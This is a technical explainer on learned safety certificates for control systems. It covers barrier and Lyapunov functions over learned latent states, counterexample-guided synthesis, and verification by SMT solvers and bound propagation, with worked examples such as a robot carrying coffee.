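# When a learned safety certificate over a learned representation can be trusted

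## What is a learned safety certificate over a learned representation?

A safety certificate is a function of a system's state. If the function satisfies certain inequalities throughout a region, this proves that the system stays safe or stable there. The theory is more than a century old, and for most of that time engineers wrote these functions by hand. A learned certificate is a neural network trained to satisfy the inequalities. It works over a learned representation when its input comes from an encoder, another network that compresses camera images or other measurements into a shorter list of numbers. Proving that the inequalities hold for those numbers does not by itself prove that the physical system is safe or stable.

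A robot arm carrying an open cup of coffee across a kitchen must not spill it, but the arm has only a camera and no sensor in the cup. Liquid keeps moving after its carrier stops, so the forces on the carrier depend on how the carrier moved seconds earlier. *Knowing What You Carry* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) simulated a pickup truck with 480 kg of water in a tank. A planner that treated the water as a rigid block chose an unsafe plan in 9 of 60 decisions near the rollover limit, even though a safe plan was available each time.

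No one has a formula for "coffee over the rim" in terms of pixels. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, name liquid spills as a hazard of this sort and build a system for a similar problem, in which a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets. An encoder turns each image into a latent state z, and a latent model predicts how z changes under an action. The two are trained together on recorded images and actions, and make up a world model. A classifier, trained on images labelled safe or failed, marks the latent states that count as failures. Finally, a safety filter, which like the latent model and classifier works on z, checks each action that the arm's ordinary controller proposes and replaces those it rates as unsafe.

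### From one state to all time

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines the system's future motion. For the cup, the state would include the arm's joint angles and speeds and the position and velocity of the coffee throughout the cup. The dynamics are the rule ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and u is the input. When a controller computes u from x, ẋ depends only on x. A true safety function h defines the safe set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0.

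A system can be in the safe set now and still be unable to avoid leaving it. Coffee that is inside the cup but moving fast toward the rim is in a safe state, yet it will spill whatever the arm does next. The engineer therefore needs a forward invariant set, which is a set that no trajectory leaves once inside. It must lie within the safe set and is usually smaller.

The oldest tool for finding such sets is the Lyapunov function, which certifies stability. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never increasing along a trajectory (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*). If V strictly decreases along trajectories everywhere except at the target, the system also converges to the target. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves this way. Every set of the form V ≤ c is forward invariant, since the system could leave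 it only if V rose, and an engineer could choose c so that the set fits inside the safe one. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) points out the drawback that every smaller set of this form is invariant too. An arm under such a rule could never take the cup back to a state with a higher V, even a safe one.

A barrier function drops that demand. It is a function φ that is non-negative only on states inside the safe set and satisfies

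∇φ·f ≥ −αφ

for a positive constant α, the barrier rate. The left side is the rate at which φ changes as the system moves. Well inside the set φ may fall, though no faster than α times its current value, and at the edge, where φ = 0, it may not fall at all. (Many authors, Dawson and colleagues among them, flip the sign, so that their barrier is negative on the safe side.)

The inequality applies to one state at a time, but it gives a guarantee for all time because it limits how fast φ can decay along any trajectory. The derivative of e^(αt)φ is e^(αt)(φ̇ + αφ), which the inequality makes non-negative. So e^(αt)φ never decreases, and φ at time t is at least φ(0)e^(−αt). If φ starts positive, it can shrink towards zero but stays positive. The argument requires no simulation, but the inequality must hold at every state in the region because a trajectory may pass through any of them.

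Robots that act on camera frames move in discrete steps, so for them the condition is that φ at the next step must be at least (1 − α) times its current value, where 0 < α ≤ 1. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for filters that work from images, but writes α for what is 1 − α here.

### A barrier worked by hand

Suppose the encoder reduced the whole cup to one number z, the height of the coffee's highest edge as a fraction of the rim, and suppose the command u set its rate of rise directly, so that ż = u. Take φ(z) = 1 − z, which is zero at the rim. The gradient of φ is −1, the inequality becomes −u ≥ −α(1 − z), and this rearranges to

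u ≤ α(1 − z).

With α = 2, the coffee may rise at up to 2 per second when z = 0, 1 when z = 0.5, 0.2 when z = 0.9, and not at all at the rim. If a controller constantly commands u = 1, starting from z = 0, the coffee reaches the rim after one second without a filter. A filter that changes the command as little as possible leaves it at 1 for half a second, until z = 0.5, and from then on lowers it to 2(1 − z). The remaining gap shrinks as 0.5e^(−2s), where s is the number of seconds since the first correction. At s = 1, z is about 0.93, and at s = 2 it is about 0.99, but it never reaches 1. With a larger α, the filter intervenes later. For α = 10, it would first do so at z = 0.9.

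Ames and colleagues build their filter on this idea. Among the inputs that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller proposed. For a large class of systems, the inequality is linear in u, so a computer can find this input quickly at every instant.

The example also shows how a barrier function can fail when a system has inputs. Suppose the arm's motion raises the coffee at 0.5 per second, and the controller's input u can lower that rate by at most 0.3. Then ż = 0.5 + u, and the inequality at the rim requires u ≤ −0.5, which the controller cannot supply. For a function to be a control barrier function (CBF), every state in its set must have an allowed input that satisfies the rate condition. So 1 − z is not a CBF, even though it locates the rim exactly. No other function would be one here either, since the coffee rises by at least 0.2 per second from any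 starting level.

### Where barrier certificates came from

Ames and colleagues trace the mathematics to Nagumo, who in the 1940s gave necessary and sufficient conditions on the motion at a set's boundary for the set to be invariant. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie brought the idea to safety verification in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Their method looks for a function B that is positive on the unsafe states, zero or negative on the starting states, and not increasing wherever B = 0. Such a function separates every trajectory from the unsafe region, so there is no need to compute or approximate the set of all states the system could reach, as other methods of the time did.

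As printed, that last condition is slightly too weak. Suppose x starts at −1 and moves right at speed 1, the unsafe states begin at x = 1, and B = x³. B is negative at the start and positive on the unsafe states, and its rate of change, 3x², is zero at the one point where B = 0. All three conditions hold, yet the system reaches the unsafe region after two seconds. This can happen because the gradient of B vanishes on the boundary, where B = 0. Ames and colleagues explicitly exclude this case and note that an earlier statement of their theorem did not. The rate condition with a fixed α also rules it out when checked over a whole neighbourhood of the boundary. With φ = −x³, the inequality requires α ≥ 30 at x = −0.1 and α ≥ 300 at x = −0.01, and the required α keeps growing as x approaches 0, so no constant is large enough.

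Ames and co-authors gave the control version its present form in work from 2014 onwards. Earlier definitions required an input that keeps the function from falling anywhere in the set. Ames and co-authors relaxed this to the α condition, which is necessary and sufficient for compact sets under mild assumptions. The condition also pushes the system back if noise knocks it slightly out of the set, as long as the inequality still holds there.

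### Why the certificate, and then the state, came to be learned

None of this gives an engineer a way to find φ. Dawson and colleagues say that constructing one by hand takes intuition and a good deal of luck. Prajna and Jadbabaie offered a partial remedy based on the fact that a polynomial equal to a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative. A standard form of convex optimisation can search for such a decomposition, and so for a polynomial barrier whose inequalities hold by construction. But the method works most directly on systems with polynomial dynamics and scales poorly as the number of state variables grows.

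Neural networks can represent far more functions, and the certificate conditions suit the way they are trained. Each inequality concerns one state, so a programmer can sample states, compute how much the network violates the inequality at each, and train the network to remove the violations. *Constructive Learning for Agile Underactuated Control* (Jimenez Rodriguez, 2026), a doctoral thesis, takes this reduction from global properties to pointwise ones as its central idea, and states that the guarantee follows only if the conditions hold throughout the region.

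*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020), an early example, trains two small networks together for a car that has to follow a straight path: a controller with 5 hidden neurons and a barrier with 10. The training points come from a 256-by-256 grid of states, and training continues until the total violation reaches zero. Zero violation at those 65,536 points doesn't guarantee that the certificate holds between them, so the paper calls the result a candidate and checks it with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers can be satisfied. Here the formula states that the certificate fails somewhere. Later methods feed each failure the solver finds back into training, in a loop known as counterexample-guided synthesis.

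The car's state was two numbers. Researchers have since learned the state as well, for two separate reasons. One is that checking a network over a region takes a prohibitive amount of computation as the dimension grows. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compresses a known state into a smaller one and verifies there. One of its experiments, which balances a pole on a cart, reduces the state from four numbers to two.

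The other problem, as the coffee cup shows, is that nobody has a usable state to begin with. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, the size that Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used in a simulated driving task, holds 49,152 numbers. Their encoder combined the image with the vehicle's heading and produced a latent state of 544 numbers. That is still far too many for an exact solution, so they trained a network to approximate one. But with a latent state, people can define a hazard such as a spill by labelling pictures of it, even if they could never write an equation for it.

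On such a robot, the camera captures an image of the real state x, and the encoder maps that image to z. E denotes the camera and encoder together, so z = E(x). The barrier inequality then applies to φ(z) and the latent model's prediction of how z moves, and does not include the real dynamics.

### Four conditions for trust

Whether a proof about z shows that the cup is safe depends on four conditions, which closely match the hypotheses of the theorem Lutkus and colleagues use to transfer a latent barrier back to the original system.

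1. The inequality holds at every latent point of a stated domain. Zero violation on the training samples does not establish this, however dense they are.

2. The latent model predicts the motion of the encoded real state within a known error γ. If the coffee climbs faster than the model predicts, a filter that enforces u ≤ 2(1 − z) on the model is enforcing something looser on the cup. A known error can be paid for with a margin; an unknown one cannot.

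3. No unsafe real state is encoded as safe. An encoder discards information, and several real states can share one z. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, use the barrier 1 − z from the worked example to show how bad this can get: the latent model is exact, the inequality holds, and a hidden second coordinate carries the real system arbitrarily far into danger while z stays put. Sensors matter here as much as encoders. For a task with hot wax, the experimenters in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) gave an arm an infrared camera beside its colour camera and compared a filter trained on both with one trained on colour alone. A colour camera can record melted wax, but it does not measure temperature.

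4. The real system stays in the domain where the other three were established. A forward invariant set seems to settle this, and in the theorem it does, because the error bound there covers every real state whose encoding falls in the domain. In practice γ comes from data, and the data cover only some of those states. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) illustrates the danger with a world model whose training data lacked any run in which the robot entered the failure region. Asked to predict such a run, the model has nothing to go on, and a filter that relies on the prediction inherits the error.

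Networks called "certificates" differ widely in how many of these conditions have been established for them. A trained candidate has low or zero violation on samples, but none of the four conditions has been established. Most filters now running on robot latents are trained candidates. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that neural approximations of safety functions lack formal guarantees, and Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy add that even a perfectly optimised latent filter would give assurance only relative to the data used to build the world model and the classifier.

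A candidate verified on the latent model satisfies condition 1. This is a theorem about the latent model, an artificial system built because it was easier to analyse. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, also note that for filters in current use, a certificate on the latent model does not automatically certify the true system.

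A guarantee about the real system needs all four conditions, numerical bounds on the errors, and a barrier with enough margin to absorb them. For the cup, two lines of algebra show that φ(z) = 1 − z passes the latent check. To guarantee that the real coffee won't spill, we must also show that z tracks the coffee's highest edge in every state the arm can bring about, with an error smaller than the margin left below the rim.

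## How does counterexample-guided synthesis produce a certificate?

Counterexample-guided synthesis (CEGIS) addresses the first of the four conditions, that the inequality holds at every point of a stated domain. A learner trains a candidate certificate on a finite set of sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole domain, including the points between samples, for a state where the candidate fails. The learner adds any such state to its samples and resumes training. The loop is easiest to follow in the main tools, which assume known equations of motion and use no encoder.

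### The loop, step by step

*Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (Abate, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) uses counterexample-guided synthesis to search for a Lyapunov function V, which must be positive and decreasing everywhere except at the target state.

1. The program draws random states from the domain. The equations of motion give the direction of travel at each one, so it doesn't need to simulate any trajectories.

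2. The learner trains a network by gradient descent. Each sample s adds ℓ(V̇(s) + m) + ℓ(m − V(s)) to the loss, where V̇ is the rate of change of V and m is a small margin (0.01 in their experiments). The function ℓ(p) equals p when p is positive and a small multiple of p when p is negative. A violated inequality therefore costs a lot, and one satisfied with room to spare earns a slight reward.

3. An SMT solver receives the trained weights as constants and the state as the unknown. It looks for a state in the domain, other than the target, where V̇ ≥ 0 or V ≤ 0. (How it can decide this for infinitely many states is the next section's subject.)

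4. If the solver finds such a state, the program adds it to the samples along with 20 random points from its neighbourhood, and returns to step 2. If the solver proves that none exists, V is a Lyapunov function on the whole domain and the loop stops.

The extra points in step 4 matter in practice. When Abate and colleagues added each counterexample without them, the network tended to overfit to it, and the solver returned a long series of nearly identical counterexamples.

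The loss for a barrier function has three parts. In this report's sign convention, they penalise φ for being negative on starting states, non-negative on unsafe states, or decreasing where φ = 0. Random samples almost never land exactly on φ = 0, so programs apply the third part to a thin band around it.

### Three rounds by hand

Take a system with two state variables,

ẋ = −x + 4y, ẏ = −y,

and the template V = x² + cy². The learner has one number to find, c. Any positive c makes V positive away from the origin, so only the rate of change is in doubt:

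V̇ = 2xẋ + 2cyẏ = −2x² + 8xy − 2cy².

The learner starts with c = 1. The solver returns the point (1, 1), where V̇ = −2 + 8 − 2 = +4. For any c, V̇ at that point is 6 − 2c, so the learner can infer from this one counterexample that c must exceed 3.

The learner tries c = 3.5. The solver returns the counterexample (2, 1), where V̇ = −8 + 16 − 7 = +1. At this point V̇ = 8 − 2c, so c must exceed 4 for V̇ to be negative there.

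It tries c = 5, which gives V̇ = −2x² + 8xy − 10y² = −2(x − 2y)² − 2y². Both terms are zero or negative, and both are zero only at the origin, so the solver finds no counterexample. The loop ends with a proof that the system is stable.

*Automated and Sound Synthesis of Lyapunov Functions with SMT Solvers* (Ahmed, Peruffo and Abate, 2020) applies this procedure with larger templates to systems of up to ten variables. Each counterexample adds two linear inequalities on the unknown coefficients, one for V and one for V̇. The learner is either an exact solver or an ordinary floating-point optimiser. The optimiser is acceptable because its rounding errors can only produce a bad candidate, which the verifier then rejects.

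### Why low training loss proves nothing between the samples

Suppose the learner had instead proposed c = 3.99. V̇ is then positive only in a thin wedge around the line x = 2y. That wedge covers about 1.3% of the directions from the origin, so a hundred samples in random directions would miss it more than a quarter of the time. In those cases, the candidate would satisfy every inequality at every sample without being a Lyapunov function.

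A network has far more freedom than one coefficient, so the gap can be much worse. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) warns that the rate condition may fail almost everywhere even when the training loss is zero. Any finite set of points has zero volume, so the condition can hold at every sampled point and still fail everywhere else. Denser sampling helps only alongside a bound on how fast the inequality can change between samples.

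Zhao and colleagues' first controller and barrier for a car reached zero loss on the training grid but failed the solver's check. They fixed this without counterexamples, by raising the margin in the rate term from 0 to 0.01 and retraining, and the new pair passed. The first barrier may still have been valid, because the solver used piecewise-linear approximations of the network. The larger margin served partly to absorb the approximation error. The verified controller kept the car within the permitted 5 units of its path, but in simulation the car settled well away from the path because the barrier conditions don't require it to follow closely. Adding loss terms for stability corrected this.

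### From Lyapunov networks to language models

Abate and colleagues demonstrated their loop on the system ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y, inside a circle of radius 100. A network with two hidden neurons, each squaring its input, needed three rounds and two counterexamples. On four polynomial systems, restricted to non-negative states, their certificates held out to radii of 100 to 1,000 and took 0.3 to 33 seconds to find. Two earlier CEGIS methods timed out beyond radius 1, and one of them had to exclude a small ball around the target. Bigger networks did not reliably help. On the first system, every network with two hidden layers timed out at radius 200, while every single-layer network succeeded.

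*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) extended the loop to barriers, and the software tool Fossil developed from this line of work. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) describes the second version, Fossil 2.0, which handles stability, safety, reaching a target, and combinations of these, and can train a controller alongside the certificate. Fossil 2.0 generates a cloud of points around each counterexample and follows the gradient towards states where the violation is larger. It rounds the network's coefficients before the check because very small ones slow the solver down, so the proof applies to the rounded network.

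Edwards and colleagues ran each benchmark ten times from different random starts. On most benchmarks, synthesis succeeded in at least nine runs. The lowest success rate was 50%, and the rate for a safety problem with eight state variables was 70%. For controllers that must reach a target, the barrier-style loss alone gave a weak training signal. Adding a term that rewards motion towards the origin raised the success rate from 80% to about 97% over 60 runs.

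Fossil 2.0 did much worse in a later test. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, ran it on the 49 of their 105 problems that it supports, and it verified 8. When they rechecked those 8 certificates under the exact conditions, with no numerical tolerance and no excluded region, 5 held and the solver's result was inconclusive for the other 3. The problems differ from Fossil's own benchmarks, and Edwards and colleagues had chosen the network's size and activation functions separately for each benchmark problem, so tuning may explain part of the difference. Still, a success rate near 100% on a tool's own benchmarks is a poor predictor of whether it will succeed on a new system.

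Cao and colleagues replace the trained network with a language model that writes the certificate as a formula. An SMT solver or the proof assistant Lean checks each condition, and the model receives any counterexamples and failed proofs before its next attempt, up to a limit of five candidates. The system produced verified certificates for 81 of the 105 problems, including 38 of the 49 given to Fossil. It solved 63 of the 81 without feedback and the other 18 with it. Using a language model doesn't weaken the guarantee because the solver or Lean still checks the certificate, which is also why Ahmed and colleagues could use an inexact optimiser.

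*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the loss over whole sets of states instead of points, so a network whose training converges is guaranteed to be valid without a separate check. Fossil, by contrast, often goes through many rounds, each with up to 1,000 passes of training.

Another weakness is that a loss made of inequalities treats all valid certificates alike, including ones that cover only a tiny region. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the network to solve Zubov's equation, whose solution W stays below 1 exactly on the states that converge to the target. For ẋ = −x + x³, one solution is W = x², which reaches 1 at x = ±1, where convergence to zero stops. An SMT solver still has to check the result, because the network only approximates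 the solution.

### When does the loop end?

The loop may never produce a certificate, even when valid ones exist. In the worked example every c above 4 is valid, but an unlucky run can go on forever. Suppose the learner tries 3, then 3.75, then 3.9375, each time covering three-quarters of the remaining distance to 4. The solver might return the counterexamples (1.3, 1) and (1.6, 1) for the first two, which require c > 3.51 and c > 3.84. Each new candidate satisfies every stored inequality but stays below 4 and fails at a new point.

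Retraining a neural network can repair the candidate in one region and break it in another, so later candidates are not necessarily closer to a valid one. The solver can also prevent the loop from ending. For formulas with sines or exponentials, Fossil uses dReal, which works to a numerical tolerance and may return a point that satisfies the condition but comes within that tolerance of violating it. Edwards and colleagues note that the loop can then keep running on a candidate that is already valid. Programs therefore limit the number of rounds, to 100 in Abate and colleagues' work and 25 for most Fossil problems.

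We can easily fix the one-coefficient example by restricting c to values between 0 and 5 and always trying the midpoint of the range that the counterexamples have not ruled out. The first candidate is 2.5. If that fails, the next is at least 3.75, and if that fails too, the third is at least 4.375, which is valid.

Chen, Molu and Fazlyab extend this idea to networks in *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees* (2024). They build on cutting-plane methods that *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) had applied to Lyapunov functions. They first train a whole network in the usual way. If it fails verification, they freeze every layer except the last. The frozen layers act as a fixed list of features, as x² and y² did above, and the barrier is a weighted sum of them. At any state, each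 barrier condition is linear in those weights. The valid weights therefore form a convex set, and each counterexample cuts away a part of the search space that contains none of them. The learner proposes weights near the centre of the remaining space, so every failure removes a substantial part of it.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the valid set contains a ball of radius r, the loop finds a valid barrier within a number of rounds on the order of n²/r², where n is the number of weights in the last layer. The theorem assumes that the verifier is always exact, and it applies only while the features and the matrix that serves as the barrier rate stay fixed. If no valid barrier exists for that combination of features and matrix, the program must retrain the whole network. This outer loop is not guaranteed to succeed, and after a set number of failed attempts the program returns a network without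 a certificate.

### What a failed search shows

A counterexample refutes one candidate. The point (1, 1) ruled out c = 1 for a system that was stable all along.

Chen and colleagues' method can also prove that no barrier exists for the chosen features and matrix, which happens when the stored counterexamples rule out all possible weights. In the worked example, a learner restricted to c ≤ 3 would learn this from its first counterexample, which requires c > 3. The system may still be safe, because the proof applies only to that family of functions. Chen and colleagues give an example of a safe linear system for which no single linear function is a barrier, but a quadratic function or a pair of linear functions works. Abate and colleagues deliberately tested on systems that have no polynomial Lyapunov function over the whole space. Their networks compute polynomials, so the loop could never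 have succeeded on an unbounded domain.

Edwards and colleagues state that no conclusion about the system follows if synthesis reaches its limit on rounds. Showing that a system is unsafe requires a trajectory that reaches an unsafe state, so a point where V̇ has the wrong sign is not enough.

### Searching a latent space

With an encoder, the learner samples latent states z, and the solver searches a region of latent space using the latent model in place of the equations of motion. This creates a new kind of false alarm, a latent point that violates the inequality but that no real state produces. For example, the state of a car moving at constant speed on flat ground has three numbers, two for position and one for heading. A smooth encoder maps those states onto a surface of at most three dimensions. In a latent space of 544 dimensions, the size Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy used for their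 driving task, that surface has zero volume, so almost every point in a box around it corresponds to no real state.

Suppose the worked system is a latent model, with z₁ and z₂ in place of x and y, and every real state encodes to a point where 0 ≤ z₂ ≤ z₁/4. The first candidate, c = 1, decreases everywhere in that wedge except at the origin, so it already works for the real states. But the solver searches the full plane and again returns (1, 1), which lies outside the wedge, and the loop rejects the candidate. A replacement exists here, but in a harder problem, points that no real state encodes to might rule out every candidate the network can express, including any that work for the real states. These spurious counterexamples never cause the loop to accept a false certificate.

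One remedy is to have the solver accept a latent point z only if some real input x satisfies E(x) = z. If the real state is known, as in the cart-and-pole experiment of Lutkus and colleagues, the formula can include this requirement, but doing so brings back the dimensions the encoder was meant to remove. If the input is a camera image, the formula would also need to describe every picture the camera could take.

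Searching only near the encoded training data takes less computation, but it is sound only if the system stays there. If the data cover a slightly wider wedge, −z₁/4 ≤ z₂ ≤ z₁/4, and the solver searches only that wedge, the candidate c = 1 passes. Yet a trajectory that starts inside, at (1, −0.2), leaves the wedge at time 0.25, and V more than doubles between times 1.3 and 2.2. At time 1.5 the trajectory crosses the line through the origin and (1, 1), so the counterexample that the restriction removed reflected a real problem. Trajectories can't leave the narrower wedge, because the ratio r = z₂/z₁ obeys ṙ = −4r² and can only shrink towards zero. The restriction is therefore sound for the narrower wedge but not for the wider one, and only an argument about where trajectories go can distinguish the two cases.

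Ordinary barrier synthesis has the same condition. Chen and colleagues define safety as avoiding the unsafe set for as long as the state remains in the workspace. For a physical system, an engineer can often choose a workspace bounded by walls or hard limits, but the edge of a training set is not a physical boundary. The engineer can instead treat every latent point outside the data region as unsafe, so the barrier must keep the latent model's state inside that region. This makes the certified set smaller, possibly empty, and keeping the real system inside the region as well requires a margin for the model error γ.

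Neither remedy lets the loop find errors in the encoder. The solver's formula contains φ, the latent model and a description of which latent points count as unsafe, and the solver takes all three as given. If the encoder E maps a full cup and a spilling one to the same z, the formula represents both as a single point, and further rounds only add more latent points. Finding this kind of error requires new observations of real cups.

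## How is a candidate certificate proved, and how large can it be?

The SMT solvers in the synthesis loop prove a certificate by showing that no state violates it. Bound propagation instead computes a lower bound on the condition's value over a region, so a positive bound proves the condition for every state there. Bound propagation works much better on large networks. The computation both methods need becomes very large as the number of state variables grows, and published proofs cover far fewer variables than a latent state of several hundred numbers.

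### Looking for a state that breaks the certificate

Abate and colleagues split the solver's search for a counterexample into two smaller searches, one for a state where V̇ ≥ 0 and one for a state where V ≤ 0. To prove V, both searches must find no such state. For a barrier function φ, one search looks for a state where φ ≥ 0 but ∇φ·f < −αφ, and the other looks for an unsafe state where φ ≥ 0.

If V and the dynamics are polynomials, a solver can settle the question exactly, because a polynomial changes sign only where it equals zero. In the earlier example, V̇ = −2x² + 8xy − 2cy². Multiplying both x and y by t multiplies V̇ by t², so the signs of V̇ along the line y = 1 determine its sign everywhere except on the x-axis, where V̇ is −2x². For c = 3.5, V̇ on that line is −2x² + 8x − 7, which is zero at about x = 1.29 and x = 2.71. These roots cut the line into three intervals, and the sign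 is constant within each. At x = 2, in the middle interval, V̇ is +1, so the point (2, 1) is a counterexample, the same one the solver returned. For c = 5, V̇ on the line is −2x² + 8x − 10, which has no roots, so testing one point is enough. V̇ is −10 at x = 0, so it is negative along the whole line.

Solvers for polynomial formulas extend this idea to several variables by dividing the space into finitely many cells. The computation required grows quickly with the size of the formula, and describing a neural network takes a long formula. On Abate and colleagues' first system, finding and proving a certificate with 200 neurons in one layer took 11 seconds for a domain of radius 10 and 372 seconds for radius 500. With two layers of 100 and 50 neurons, it took 10 seconds at radius 10 and 158 seconds at radius 50, and timed out at radius 100.

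### What dReal's tolerance means

No algorithm can decide every formula that also contains sines. The solver dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced in 2013, avoids this problem by accepting a small numerical error δ that the user chooses. It covers the domain with boxes and computes the range of each expression over each box. It discards the boxes where the negated condition can't hold and splits the others. The search ends with one of two answers.

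"Unsat" means that no state in the domain satisfies the negated condition. This answer is exact despite the tolerance, so it proves the certificate. "δ-sat" means that the negated condition has a solution once every inequality in it is loosened by δ. The state that dReal returns may be a real counterexample, or it may satisfy only the loosened condition. Evaluating the candidate at that state can show which, but if the state satisfies only the loosened condition, the certificate is neither proved nor refuted.

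States close to the target almost violate the Lyapunov decrease condition, because V̇ has to reach zero at the target. Let ẋ = −x and V = x², so that V̇ = −2x², and set δ = 0.001. The loosened search looks for a state where V̇ ≥ −0.001, and every x within about 0.022 of the target satisfies this. So dReal can return δ-sat for a valid Lyapunov function. A smaller δ shrinks this interval but never removes it. The usual remedy is to exclude a neighbourhood of the target from the search. If the search covers only |x| ≥ 0.03, V̇ is at most −0.0018, so dReal must return unsat.

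This weakens the guarantee. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) limits its proof for continuous-time systems to states where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the inner set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there, but it may never settle at the target. One of the paper's discrete-time examples instead covers the whole domain but allows a small violation, requiring only that V at the next step be less than 0.9V + 0.000001. As long as the state stays in the domain, this guarantees only that V falls to about 0.00001.

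Barrier functions usually avoid the problem. The system is at rest at the target, so the rate condition there is just αφ ≥ 0, and φ is normally well above zero.

### Bounding a whole region at once

Suppose we want to prove that

F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1

is positive for every x between −1 and 1. ReLU(x) is the larger of x and 0, and many networks apply it at every neuron. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −0.5x is at least −0.5, so F is at least −0.4. This is inconclusive. The bound is so low because it combines the value of ReLU for a negative x with the value of −0.5x at x = 1, and no single x produces both.

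A linear relaxation preserves the dependence on x by replacing ReLU with a straight line that lies below it, such as 0.5x on this interval. Substituting this line gives F ≥ 0.5x − 0.5x + 0.1 = 0.1, which proves that F is positive. Any slope s between 0 and 1 gives a valid line sx, and the resulting lower bound on F is 0.1 − |s − 0.5|. Slopes between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore prove that F is positive, while s = 0 gives −0.4, which is no better than the interval bound.

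For a full network, the verifier works backward from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons, then replaces each neuron with a line to get a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. It repeats this until only the input remains. For a lower bound, a neuron with a positive weight needs a line below it, and one with a negative weight a line above it. In the example, the line above is 0.5x + 0.5, which gives F ≤ 0.6, the exact maximum. Li and colleagues compare the computation needed for one such pass to that needed for a gradient. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find good slopes for the lines, which are the α in its name.

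If the bound is still too low, the verifier splits the region and bounds each part separately, a method called branch-and-bound. Suppose the verifier uses only the weak line with s = 0 on intervals that contain zero in their interior. Splitting [−1, 1] at zero completes the proof in the example, because ReLU is exactly 0 on the left half and exactly x on the right. F is then at least 0.1 on both halves. Splitting at 0.5 instead leaves [−1, 0.5] with a bound of −0.15. Halving the unresolved interval twice more leaves [−0.25, 0.125], where the bound is 0.0375, so the proof takes three splits instead of one.

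With many variables, the choice of where to split strongly affects the running time. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues generally prefer to cut the side along which the linear bound changes most. The verifier can also split a neuron's behaviour instead of the input, into active and inactive cases. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to the multipliers that include this case information in the bounds. Before any of this, the program runs a quick gradient search for a counterexample, since a bad candidate often fails somewhere easy to find. If time runs out, the result is "unknown".

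Splitting doesn't automatically fix the trouble near the target. Suppose the state shrinks to 0.8 times its value at each step, V = |x|, and V must fall by at least 10% per step. The condition is 0.8|x| − 0.9|x| ≤ 0, which is always true. But on an interval from −h to h, any straight line above 0.8|x| is at least 0.8h at zero, and any straight line below |x| is at most 0 there, so the computed upper bound stays positive however small h is. On an interval from 0 to h, both terms are exactly linear and the proof is immediate. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore adjusts the splitting rule to favour cuts at the target.

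Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits, but each bound takes more computation. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses information about how quickly a network's slope and curvature can change, which requires slightly more computation per region but far fewer regions. It still excludes a set of states and proves the inequality only to a chosen accuracy.

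### Gradients, products and sets that are not boxes

The rate condition for a barrier contains ∇φ·f, so a verifier has to bound the network's gradient as well as its value. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer. Each matrix combines the layer's weights with the slopes of its activation functions. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) bounds those slopes above and below with lines, then combines the layers one by one.

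That leaves products of two uncertain quantities, which are not linear. McCormick relaxation replaces each product with a linear bound. Suppose a gradient component g lies between 1 and 2, and the matching component f of the motion lies between −1 and 1. Both g − 1 and f + 1 are non-negative, so their product is too. Expanding (g − 1)(f + 1) ≥ 0 gives

gf ≥ f − g + 1.

The right side is linear, and it falls short of the true product by exactly (g − 1)(f + 1), which is at most 2. If a split halves both ranges, the largest possible error drops to 0.5, so splitting tightens the bound quickly here.

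Vertovec and colleagues approximate the dynamics in each region by a linear function plus a guaranteed bound on the remainder. They use triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of boxes, because the barrier condition couples the variables, which makes cuts along single axes less effective. In each region, the program tries to prove the condition with one set of bounds and refute it with the opposite set. If neither succeeds, it splits the region across its longest edge.

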